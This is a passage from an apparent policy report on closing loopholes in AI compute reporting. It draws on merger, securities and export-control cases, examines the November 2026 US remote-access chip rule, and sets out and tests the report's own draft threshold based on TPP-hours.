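After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a test of whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the notice. Toshiba's need for money was legitimate, but only delaying the notice let it get the money in time. A structure that lowers the parties' taxes and happens to remove the need for a notice would be acceptable.

HSF Kramer considers the FTC staff's test too simple. It argues that parties who set a price just below the threshold haven't broken the rule, even if they did so to avoid reporting, because they have bought less than the reportable amount. It also defends a venture in which two companies hold 49% each and an outsider holds 2%, as long as nobody plans to buy the outsider's share later. The staff's test would seem to catch both. HSF Kramer would instead look for signs of subterfuge, such as a hidden agent, full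 payment before the notice, or a structure that changes once the review is over. This approach fits the cases the agencies have brought, though the text of the rule requires only a purpose of avoiding reporting and doesn't mention subterfuge.

This disagreement affects ordinary deals. A company can pay its shareholders a special dividend just before a sale, which lowers the company's value and may bring the price below the threshold. Under informal guidance dating from 2003, such dividends never counted as avoidance devices. FTC staff later withdrew that guidance, so whether a dividend counts now depends on the circumstances.

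In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a maker of chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive and many of its key engineers. FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset under the merger notification rules, and hiring people isn't an acquisition, so the companies filed no notification. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this structure to avoid scrutiny.

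HSF Kramer responds that the deal has real economic effects and none of the features of the earlier cases. Groq still exists and can license the technology to others. The senators worry that Groq's licence will be worth less to anyone else now that its engineers have left. Both points can be right. If a legislature wants notice of such deals, it would do better to list large licences and group hirings in the notification rules than to leave officials to prove a motive. As with rented chips under export controls, an anti-avoidance clause is a poor substitute for a definition that covers the transaction.

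### Swaps and the CSX case

US securities law requires investors to disclose when they become the beneficial owners of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. A beneficial owner is anyone with the power to vote or sell shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. The rule lets the company and other investors know that somebody may be trying to gain control.

A cash-settled total return swap gives an investor the gains and losses on shares without that power. Suppose a fund agrees a swap with a bank on one million shares priced at $40. If the price rises to $45, the bank pays the fund $5 million, and if it falls to $35, the fund pays the bank the same amount. The fund also receives the value of any dividends and pays the bank interest. Banks usually buy the shares themselves to cover the risk. The fund may expect a friendly bank to vote the shares as the fund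 wants, or to sell them to it when the swap ends.

The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) used such swaps in its campaign to change the management of CSX, an American railway company. It built up exposure to more than 14% of the shares and divided the swaps among eight banks so that no bank would have to report a stake above 5%. In *CSX v. TCI* (2008), Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, applied a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule against plans or schemes to evade disclosure and found that TCI had used the swaps for that purpose. This let him avoid ruling on whether such swaps always make someone a beneficial owner. SEC staff had advised him that they normally don't.

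His finding had little effect on the contest, because he concluded that he couldn't stop TCI from voting its shares, and candidates from TCI's slate won seats on the board. The appeals court judges were divided on the swaps and left the question open in their full opinion in 2011. Three years of litigation had produced a trial court finding about one fund's motive, but no general rule.

Since 2009, Britain has required investors to disclose large positions in contracts such as swaps, and the European Union adopted a comparable requirement in 2013. Investors must count instruments with an economic effect similar to holding shares, even if they settle only in cash. The rules apply automatically, regardless of why an investor chose a swap.

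The SEC considered a narrower version for investors who held cash-settled derivatives in order to influence control of a company, but in October 2023 it issued guidance instead. It also clarified that investors who already have to file must describe their swaps, and it shortened the main filing deadline from ten days to five business days. An American investor who holds only swaps can therefore still build economic exposure to more than 5% of a company's shares without making this kind of disclosure.

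A compute rule could borrow the European method, but it has to measure substance by the use of the chips, regardless of who profits from them. Swaps matter in securities law because they let investors profit from shares without owning them.

### Measuring behaviour at a threshold

Court cases show individual schemes but not how common they are. Economists estimate this by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of transactions just below a threshold. They sort transactions into narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many transactions each band would contain without the threshold, and economists compare these estimates with the actual numbers.

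Suppose an authority had records of several hundred compute contracts and a reporting threshold of 18 million chip-hours. The invented figures below show what bunching would look like.

| Contract size, million chip-hours | Estimate from the curve | Actual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 45 | 45 |
| 17 to 18 | 40 | 70 |
| 18 to 19 | 36 | 14 |
| 19 to 20 | 33 | 25 |
| 20 to 21 | 30 | 30 |

There are 30 more contracts than expected just below the threshold, an excess of 75%, and 30 fewer just above it. The matching numbers suggest that customers who would otherwise have bought slightly more have moved below the threshold. The result depends on the fitted curve and on how wide a range around the threshold the economist leaves out when fitting it. Some of the excess may also come from managers' preference for round budgets, which would put many contracts just under $50 million even without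 a reporting rule. The best check is to look at contracts of the same size from before the threshold existed or after it moved.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) compares contracts from before and after a Czech reform that introduced thresholds below which public officials could invite bidders of their choice instead of holding an open competition. After the reform, contracts began to cluster just below the thresholds, particularly in construction and services. These contracts also went more often to companies with anonymous owners. This makes the study more convincing, because a harmless preference for slightly smaller contracts wouldn't explain the change in winners.

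Bunching below a threshold is evidence that people respond to it, but not that they break the law. A bunching study would count a developer that cuts its order from 18.5 million chip-hours to 17.9 million, even though that developer has obtained less compute and owes no report. A developer that splits an 18.5 million chip-hour purchase between two accounts may appear in the data as two contracts of 9.25 million, far below the threshold, and the study would then miss it. The same limits apply to the clustering that SEC staff found in lease terms in 2005.

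Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) measured the effect of removing a duty to report. In 2001 the United States raised the threshold for merger notices from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann compared deals between competitors with other deals, and newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required a notice. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors increased. The legal standard for mergers had not changed and the agencies could still challenge exempt deals, so companies were evidently responding to the expectation that nobody would review them.

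The finding supports the idea that a duty to report can affect what companies do even when the transaction needs no permission. But it may overstate what a compute notice would achieve, because a merger notice starts a waiting period and can lead to a lawsuit that blocks the deal, while a compute report would only give the authority information.

### Automatic rules, intent and their costs

The table sorts the tools by whether anyone must prove a purpose.

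| Tool | Proof of purpose | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day cash aggregation | None, but the bank must know whose cash it is | Millions of unread reports; doubt about what to record |
| Structuring offence | Needed | Seizures of apparently lawful money |
| Economic substance test | Needed only for the second part | Doubt about when the test applies |
| Step-transaction doctrine | Depends on which test the court uses | Different tests, different answers |
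| Merger Rule 801.90 | Needed | Few cases; uncertainty for ordinary deals |
| SEC rule on schemes to evade | Needed | Long litigation with no general answer |
| British and European rules on swaps | None | More positions to track and disclose |

When an automatic rule is applied wrongly, someone files an unnecessary report, whereas a mistake about intent can cost a shopkeeper $74,000 or leave two companies unsure for months whether they may close a deal. It therefore makes sense to have automatic rules cover every form of avoidance the drafter can foresee, and to keep the intent-based clause for the rest. The clause is safer if its normal consequence is a late report, with penalties only for people who knew about the duty and hid the facts.

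An automatic rule still needs a clause that lets officials look at the substance of an arrangement. The Treasury's same-day rule missed transactions spread over successive days, and the 50% ownership rule missed Beazer's partnership. No list of forms will be complete, but a company has less reason to search for an unlisted form if it knows officials can look at the substance.

### Limits of the comparison

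Compute reporting would involve far fewer parties than cash reporting. US institutions file more than 20 million cash reports a year, while BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its proposed thresholds in 2024. An authority could read every report and call every company, so excess filings would be a much smaller problem than in banking. But bunching analysis would be nearly useless, because if three of 15 companies had contracts just below the threshold, that could easily be chance.

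Compute contracts are also far larger than the payment in Ratzlaf's case. Ratzlaf could split his payment in an afternoon, but a developer that wants 10,000 chips negotiates for weeks with lawyers and lenders. Drafts and emails from those negotiations may reveal why the parties chose a structure, which makes intent easier to prove than it is for a shopkeeper. But good lawyers can supply a business reason for almost any structure. Penalties would also have to reflect the size of the deal. The $5 million that Canon and Toshiba paid would be a minor expense in a five-year compute contract worth billions.

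The most awkward difference is that compute has no uniform unit. A bank can add up dollars because they are all worth the same, and an investor can add up ordinary shares in CSX because each carries the same vote. Hours on different chips must first be converted using a measure such as TPP, and companies can then choose chips that the formula undercounts. Merger law comes closest, because parties sometimes have to value assets for which nobody has paid cash. But they do so once per deal, whereas a compute register would need a new conversion rate for each generation of chips.

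## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its latest export rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on access to computing power instead of the sale of chips. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before certain chips go to foreign data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries. It contains a few reporting duties, but no general duty to report large amounts of compute. For example, a French developer that rents 10,000 H100s in France to train a model for European customers needs no licence and files nothing.

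The threshold is still a useful model for a reporting rule, because it covers rented, free and outsourced compute without listing types of contract. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, but the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and details may change. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

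### How section 744.24 works

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. As the National Law Review quotes it, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its goods are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access" to compute above 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" a covered company. A covered company has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier has to answer five questions:

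1. Are the goods advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software or technology?
2. Are they going to a data centre outside the United States?
3. Does that data centre supply compute to a covered company, or to someone who uses it for one?
4. Does this compute exceed 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones?
5. Does the supplier know this, or does the rule presume that it knows?

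If every answer is yes, the supplier needs a licence, and BIS decides applications case by case. For direct sales to covered companies, BIS applies a presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips for China or Macau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a large cluster abroad than of buying one.

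Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement. Export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of US parts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot use this exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

### The limit in chips and racks

BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into hardware, but the National Law Review made these estimates:

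| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million TPP, just below the limit, and a fourth brings the total to 15.6 million. The figure of 758 H100 chips depends on rounding in the data sheet. At the chip's 16-bit value of 15,824 TPP, 758 chips would fall about 5,400 TPP short of the limit, but BIS uses the highest value for any number format.

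The limit is low compared with earlier ones. The AI Diffusion Rule let each recipient have 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, though it counted shipments rather than access. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The chips in a cluster of 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, and the whole installation perhaps one. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would take about 386 days to reach the European training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit would be very low for general reporting, but BIS applies it only to compute for covered companies.

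### Customers behind the customer

The words "to or for" extend the limit beyond the company that signs the rental contract. In the preamble, the explanatory text that accompanies the rule, BIS describes three situations in which a data centre's customer is not itself a covered company but still brings the compute within the rule. The customer may be training a model for a covered company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

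Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in the Netherlands and trains a model for a Chinese retailer. The retailer never logs in to the machines and may not know where they are, but all 15.8 million TPP count because the machines are used for its purposes.

Providing models is harder to measure. If a French developer rents 5,000 H100s abroad and uses 50 of them to answer questions from a Chinese customer, the relevant compute could be the 50 chips (0.8 million TPP) or all 5,000 (79 million TPP). Counting only the 50 seems more sensible, because otherwise one small customer could bring a whole cluster within the rule. But someone would then have to work out each customer's share, which changes from hour to hour.

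Under a note to section 744.24, the supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any customer "directly or indirectly". BIS included this to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) observes that control, as well as ownership, seems relevant under the note to who counts as an ultimate parent. This matters for a Singaporean company in which a Chinese group holds 40% of the shares but appoints most of the board.

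### Presumed knowledge

A licensing rule based on what a supplier knows would normally reward suppliers for not asking questions, so BIS made a missing answer count against the supplier. A data centre "declining or being unable to provide" enough information is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a prohibited use, according to the wording quoted by the National Law Review. The supplier must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or obtain a licence. Even without the presumption, "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so the rule can apply before a supplier is certain.

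For example, a server maker has an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Brazil. The data centre says its largest customer is a reseller and it does not know who uses the reseller's capacity. That answer creates the presumption even if it is honest. The data centre could ask the reseller for a list of users, or limit the reseller to fewer than 758 chips.

The government needs few resources to obtain information this way, because each supplier has a commercial reason to get answers and can refuse to ship without them. But a dishonest data centre can still invent a customer list. The presumption also gives suppliers a reason to turn away legitimate buyers who cannot make their own customers disclose ownership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to that information, so data centres may have to renegotiate.

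### New uses for installed chips

The rule continues to apply after chips are delivered. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covers. Suppose a data centre bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers, and in 2027 offers 800 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are and under its control, because the subsidiary would have access to 12.7 million TPP. It needs the licence even if somebody else imported the chips. WilmerHale points out that data centres owned by US companies have no exemption.

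An operator in another country might not know about the rule, so suppliers that ship chips without a licence must notify the recipient. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain that supplying covered companies above the limit will require a licence, and that whoever uses the chips this way must obtain it.

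Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that operators must have the licence by then, not just a pending application. Operators that miss the date face "future export restrictions", and BIS has not explained what happens to those that apply in time but receive no decision.

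BIS did not define "significant volume" either. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes it to mean more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale thinks BIS probably intended this. That is the natural reading, since a lower figure would be stricter on old customers than on new ones. But an operator renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company cannot be sure whether its volume is significant, and the 90-day deadline leaves it little time to find out.

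### What an access test makes irrelevant

Under section 744.24, a covered company has access to the same 12 million TPP whether it pays cash, gives the data centre shares, uses free credits or pays nothing, so there is no price to dispute or market value to impute. Who holds title to the chips doesn't matter either. A special-purpose company may own them, a second company may operate them and a third may resell the capacity, but the rule still depends on who obtains access and for whom.

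"Will provide" also covers access that has not begun, so a supplier cannot ignore a signed contract just because the customer won't log in until next year. It is less clear whether an option counts before the customer exercises it. Since "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, an option the customer is almost certain to use probably would count, while a speculative one would not.

However, section 744.24 counts only the TPP of chips in the covered export categories. The definition of aggregate TPP adds up "specified" chips or equipment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A chip designed to stay just outside the control, as Nvidia's H20 was under the 2023 tiers, would then add nothing to the total. At 2,370 TPP each, 10,000 such chips would have a combined 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the limit.

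### Adding customers and sites together

Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer on whether the operator must add the two amounts, and advises operators to measure aggregate TPP across their whole customer base. Katten recommends tracking it "per customer group", which would count the two companies separately.

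Separate totals make sense if BIS wants to limit how much compute any one Chinese developer can use, because two competitors are unlikely to train a model together. A combined total is more suitable if BIS wants to limit the compute that a data centre supplies to China as a whole. Until BIS chooses, the combined total is safer for an operator to use.

The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together, but the exact meaning of "linked" is uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes sites whose physical or digital connections let them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Katten lists the same three features but joins them with "or" instead of "and". Two sites that move jobs between them but keep no copies of each other's data would be linked under Katten's version but might not be under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's. The National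 Law Review quotes BIS as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so the sites need no dedicated cable.

BIS chose a functional test instead of a minimum network speed, such as the 300 gigabits per second in its 2024 reporting proposal. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by slowing the link between two sites to just under a set speed. But the operator must judge whether its sites work "as a unified whole", which is much harder to check than a network speed. For example, most cloud companies use one account system for all their data centres, but a shared login page alone should probably not count as linking them.

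The rule does not add together chips at unlinked sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators and obtain 7,000 chips, or 111 million TPP, without exceeding the limit at any of them. No operator would know about the other nine contracts. This gap may be acceptable in a rule meant to keep covered companies away from large, tightly connected clusters, but a rule meant to measure a customer's total compute would need a central register.

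### How long the access lasts

The limit does not specify a duration. Under a literal reading, a customer who rents 758 H100s for one hour exceeds it. That rental would cost about $2,100 at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour. A customer who rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the limit and gets 6.6 million chip-hours, worth about $18 million. BIS is unlikely to pursue the first customer, and operators might argue that an hour of access is not a "significant volume". But Legal 500 and Jones Day both tie that phrase to the 12 million TPP limit, which does not depend on time.

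The lack of a time period also makes on-demand rentals hard to count. If a customer uses 500 H100s one week and a different 500 the next, it has had access to 1,000 chips but never more than 500 at once. If its account lets it use any of 10,000 chips, it arguably has access to all 10,000 from the first day. The best interpretation seems to be the peak number of chips available to the customer at one time, because that reflects how large a training run the customer could start.

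### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not apply to chips installed in the United States. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that stays in Virginia has gone through none of these. According to the National Law Review, a covered company can therefore rent from a US facility without triggering the new provision, however many chips it uses. (Other sanctions may still prevent a particular customer from renting.)

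This is a large exception, given how much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. One defence is that the US government can more easily inspect a data centre in Virginia, or order it to cut off a customer, than one in Malaysia. But the government first has to know about the customer, and the January 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers never became a final rule.

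### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre needs no licence to provide compute, in any amount, only for a "commercial recommender system". The definition covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An online shop's product suggestions qualify, but anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not. The supplier must send BIS a report stating the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier has made.

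Katten found that this exclusion conflicts with the preamble, which lets operators serve recommender systems for 90 days but then requires a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

The exclusion also makes a rule that otherwise depends on access depend partly on use. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model overnight, and a provider usually cannot tell which its customer is doing. The word "exclusively" means that one night of training would end the exemption, but BIS will often have to rely on the customer's word that this has not happened. For reporting, it would be simpler to include recommender systems in the total and let the customer describe the use.

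### The older rule and its 50% test

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret an existing provision, section 744.23(a)(3). Since October 2023, this has required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS maintains that the phrase has always included exports on behalf of such a company, even if the chips went to someone else. Examples are a company that bought the chips through an intermediary and one that was the only or main remote user of a data centre. In the passage Holland & Knight quotes, BIS says a main user is one with "greater than 50 percent of total compute".

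The 50% test and the 12 million limit measure different things. The table applies both to a single covered company that rents H100s.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the company uses | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |

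A percentage is a poor measure of how much compute someone has. If the first data centre added 300 chips for other customers, the covered company's share would fall from 60% to 46%, although it would still have the same 600 chips. The percentage does help show whom a data centre was built for, which is closer to what "for an entity" means.

The reinterpretation applies to exports made since 2023, so it has serious consequences for companies that relied on a narrower reading. BIS says that anyone who violated section 744.23 under the new reading "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first, which is sensible because a company that discloses such an export may find it harder to argue later that the export was lawful.

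### Monthly reports and other provisions

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must then report to BIS every month. According to Katten, a report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. An exporter that ships on 31 March 2027 must therefore file the next day.

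These reports are the closest thing in the rule to a compute-reporting duty, but they cover only shipments. BIS will learn that a US cloud company received 5,000 chips in Malaysia, but not who rents them. Section 744.24 still applies despite the exclusion, so the cloud company would still need a licence before giving a covered company access to more than 12 million TPP.

Most transfers to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, though certain approved recipients need none. BIS made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip is not advanced when its designer has links to certain countries. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad. BIS also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its exception for small volumes and its controls on model weights.

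### Authority to regulate a service

The legal dispute is over whether BIS may control computing as a service. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it previously advised that the export regulations did not cover cloud computing. It now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA.

WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule. It points mainly to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not become law and would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips and other technology through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, and Congress described it as an expansion of the agency's authority. An agency that asks for a power probably doubts that it already has it, though agencies also ask for legislation to settle arguments they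 expect to win.

BIS's case is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a covered company. The shipment is a physical export, and BIS has long restricted exports according to how the recipient will use them. Its case is weaker when an operator abroad gives a new customer access to chips it has owned for years. No chip moves, so BIS has to rely on the existing definition of a transfer, which includes a change of end use within a foreign country.

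The 90-day licence for existing services is the hardest to defend. If a data centre has rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 and continues to do so, it exports nothing and does not change how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS could argue that the rental was already unlawful under the 2023 rule, but its 50% reading would not support that argument if the Chinese company used only a fifth of the data centre's compute.

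## Drafting a threshold that follows the computing power supplied

A general reporting rule could use the access test from the November 2026 rule, add a time period and count compute at every site, including those in the United States. The draft below is this report's own, based on the rules and cases already described. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. Quantity. A user must report if it obtains more than 300 billion TPP-hours of compute in any 12 consecutive months. TPP-hours are a chip's TPP multiplied by the hours for which the user may use it, added up over all AI chips in data centres.
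2. Capacity. A user must also report if it can use more than 100 million TPP at once for more than 72 hours in any 30 days.
3. Right to use. A user obtains compute if it owns the chips, may use them, may direct their work, or has someone else run them for its purposes. The form of the contract and the payment, if any, make no difference.
4. Date. The duty starts when the user signs, first gets access or first pays, whichever comes earliest.
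5. User. The user is the person or company for whose purposes the chips work. Its total includes the compute of companies linked to it by ownership of at least half the shares or by control, and of companies that have agreed to train the same model with it.
6. Value. A user must also report if the compute it obtains in any 12 consecutive months has an imputed market value above $50 million.
7. Substance. The authority may disregard an arrangement that changes nothing significant except whether someone has to report.
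8. Contents. A user that passes half of any limit sends a short notice. One that passes the whole limit sends an itemised report.
9. Revision. The authority reviews every number once a year and gives six months' notice of changes.

### Quantity, capacity and time

The first limit equals about 19 million H100 chip-hours, worth about $52 million at the October 2026 transaction price. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours provide 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European training threshold but only about a quarter of the Californian one. The 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s supplies 342 billion TPP-hours, the same as a rental of 5,000 for 180 days. A limit on installed capacity alone would treat those two deals differently, and a limit in FLOP would require figures that suppliers don't have.

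Owned chips count for every hour after delivery, whether or not they are running. A buyer of about 2,160 H100s would therefore exceed 300 billion TPP-hours within a year. Counting only active hours would be fairer to a company that is waiting for a power connection, but somebody would have to log and check every chip's activity.

The capacity limit equals about 6,320 H100s. A user with that many would need 125 days to reach the quantity limit, so clause 2 mainly gives earlier notice of users who could train a large model quickly. The 72-hour minimum excludes brief tests. Without it, a user would have to report renting 6,400 chips for an hour, which costs about $17,500. The 72 hours don't have to be consecutive, because otherwise a short break would reset the count.

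The 12 months can lie in the future. If a developer signs in 2027 for compute to be supplied in 2029, the hours already count toward 2029's total and the report is due in 2027. If the limit applied to calendar years, a developer could stay under it by splitting its compute between December and January. An 18-month window would bring in more ordinary customers, and the notice required at half the limit already covers most slower training runs. A developer that spreads the 342 billion TPP-hours evenly over 18 months obtains 228 billion in any 12, which is below the full limit but well above half of it.

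### Rights, dates and users

Clause 3 could instead list the covered contracts, such as sales, leases and cloud rentals. A list is easier to apply, but it misses any contract it doesn't name. A single broad term can be unclear. WilmerHale point out that the November 2026 rule never defines "remote access", although that is the rule's subject. The draft avoids the term and names four things a user can do with chips. The fourth, having someone else run them, covers managed training and purchases of a model's answers.

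Heim and colleagues excluded supplying ready-made AI models from the definition of a compute provider, though they thought similar duties could work there too. Under the draft, a company with its own data centre is both supplier and user, so it can't avoid the threshold by calling its consumption "internal".

Clause 5 needs a rule for shared services, because chips used to answer questions for millions of people serve the purposes of all of them. Attributing the hours to the company that runs the service seems most practical, except that a customer whose share exceeds 30 billion TPP-hours in 12 months is the user of that share.

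Each of the three dates in clause 4 covers a case the other two miss. Signing gives the earliest warning of an ordinary contract. First access covers free trials and transfers within a group, where there may be nothing to sign. First payment covers a buyer that pays in advance under an informal agreement. The start of training would be too late, and the supplier may not know when it happens. The report should list an unexercised option but count it towards the total only if the holder has already paid most of the price. Because the dates are early, some reports will describe compute that never arrives, as would have happened with Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent, so the user must be able to correct them.

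Counting only the company that signs would let a group split a purchase among subsidiaries, though it would be easier than clause 5 because the supplier already knows the signer's name. Mondaq's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements For Advanced AI Models And Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that BIS's 2024 proposal didn't mention subsidiaries of US companies, which apparently left them out. BIS did count related companies in one of its 2025 conditions for trusted data-centre operators, which it has since rescinded. That condition limited the share of AI computing power that certain operators could transfer or install abroad, measured in aggregate TPP across the operator and its related companies.

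The last part of clause 5 follows Casper and colleagues, who count several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. The draft also includes informal agreements, but only if the companies are training the same model. A university and a company that share a building, or even a research programme, still count as separate developers.

### Value, substance and contents

The money trigger in clause 6 counts all compute, including compute for which the chip-hours are known. This matters for a developer that rents chips and also buys answers from another company's model. Suppose the rented chips supply 160 billion TPP-hours, worth about $28 million, and the answers have a list price of $30 million. If the other company won't disclose how much compute the answers took, only the rented hours can be counted toward the quantity limit, and they are just over half of it. But the combined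 value is about $58 million, which meets the money trigger, so the developer must report.

To keep rising rents from bringing smaller users under the reporting requirement, the authority should update the $50 million figure along with its price table. Dropping the money trigger would be simpler, but would leave out large purchases for which nobody has a record of the chips.

Clause 7 adapts the first part of the economic substance test in US tax law, so the authority doesn't have to prove a motive. A clause based on purpose, like the one in US merger law, would cover more arrangements and leave more companies unsure whether it applied to them. To keep clause 7 narrow, the authority should have to explain in writing what it is disregarding. A company covered by the clause would usually have to report within 30 days and would face penalties only for deliberate concealment.

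Casper and colleagues suggest that the itemised report describe each development activity and its purpose, justify every estimate and exemption, and show the calculation as well as the total. A purchase report needs less, but for each supply of compute it should give the supplier, the site, the type and number of chips, the dates, the TPP-hours, the amount billed and anything else the user gave in return. Separate entries let the authority match the report with each supplier's figures, which it couldn't do with a single total. Casper and colleagues also warn about the security of sensitive information that companies share with regulators. A file showing where every large AI developer keeps its chips would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services, so the form shouldn't also ask for model designs or training data.

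They recommend updating thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months. That schedule suits a price table but is too frequent for the main limits, because cloud contracts can run for years. In 2024 BIS said only that it expected to update its technical parameters as necessary. A fixed annual review date is better because a busy agency can postpone an optional review indefinitely.

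### Seven forms of the same compute

To compare the draft with three simpler thresholds, suppose a developer can obtain 90 days' use of 10,000 H100s in any of seven ways, and in each case uses all of it to train one model. Each simpler threshold is low enough that an ordinary cash rental exceeds it, so if it misses another arrangement, the cause is its counting method rather than its level.

- The chip definition covers 8,000 or more chips that a customer buys, leases or rents under one contract.
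- The operations definition covers 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in one training run by one company.
- The billing definition covers $50 million or more that a provider bills for compute under one contract.

| Form of the deal | Chips | Operations | Billing | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash rental | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rental at a 60% discount | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment in shares | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
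| Lease through a special-purpose company | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed-fee managed training | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Three affiliates at three providers | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Three successive 30-day contracts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The billing definition misses the discount because the bill is only $23.7 million, and the payment in shares because there is no bill. In the lease, the developer might pay $40 million to the special-purpose company for the bare chips and $15 million to a landlord for space, power and staff, so neither bill reaches $50 million. Each affiliate's bill and each 30-day contract comes to about $19.7 million, which is also below $50 million. It is unclear whether the definition covers the managed service, because the provider might charge $65 million for a finished model and list no compute on the invoice.

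The chip definition misses managed training because the contract doesn't mention chips, and it misses the affiliates because each rents only about 3,333 chips. Its other results depend on the deals using H100s. About 4,400 of Nvidia's newer B200s have the same aggregate TPP as 10,000 H100s, and if the deals used B200s to supply the same TPP, the chip definition would miss all seven.

The operations definition does well because it does not depend on price or contract form. The only doubtful case is the affiliates, which each perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the result depends on whether "one company" includes its affiliates. But all these results assume that the developer trains a single model at 40% utilisation. If it trained two models of equal size, each would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the definition would cover none of the seven deals. At 30% utilisation, a single model would also fall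 below the threshold. The authority would have to rely on the developer to report both the number of models and the utilisation.

Under the draft, a supplier can calculate the total in every case from the type of chip and the hours, so the discount and the shares do not affect it. The special-purpose company owns the chips, but the developer directs them. In the managed service, the provider runs the chips for the developer's purposes. The three short contracts exceed the quantity limit only when the third is signed, but the first exceeds the capacity limit because it gives the developer 158 million TPP for 30 days.

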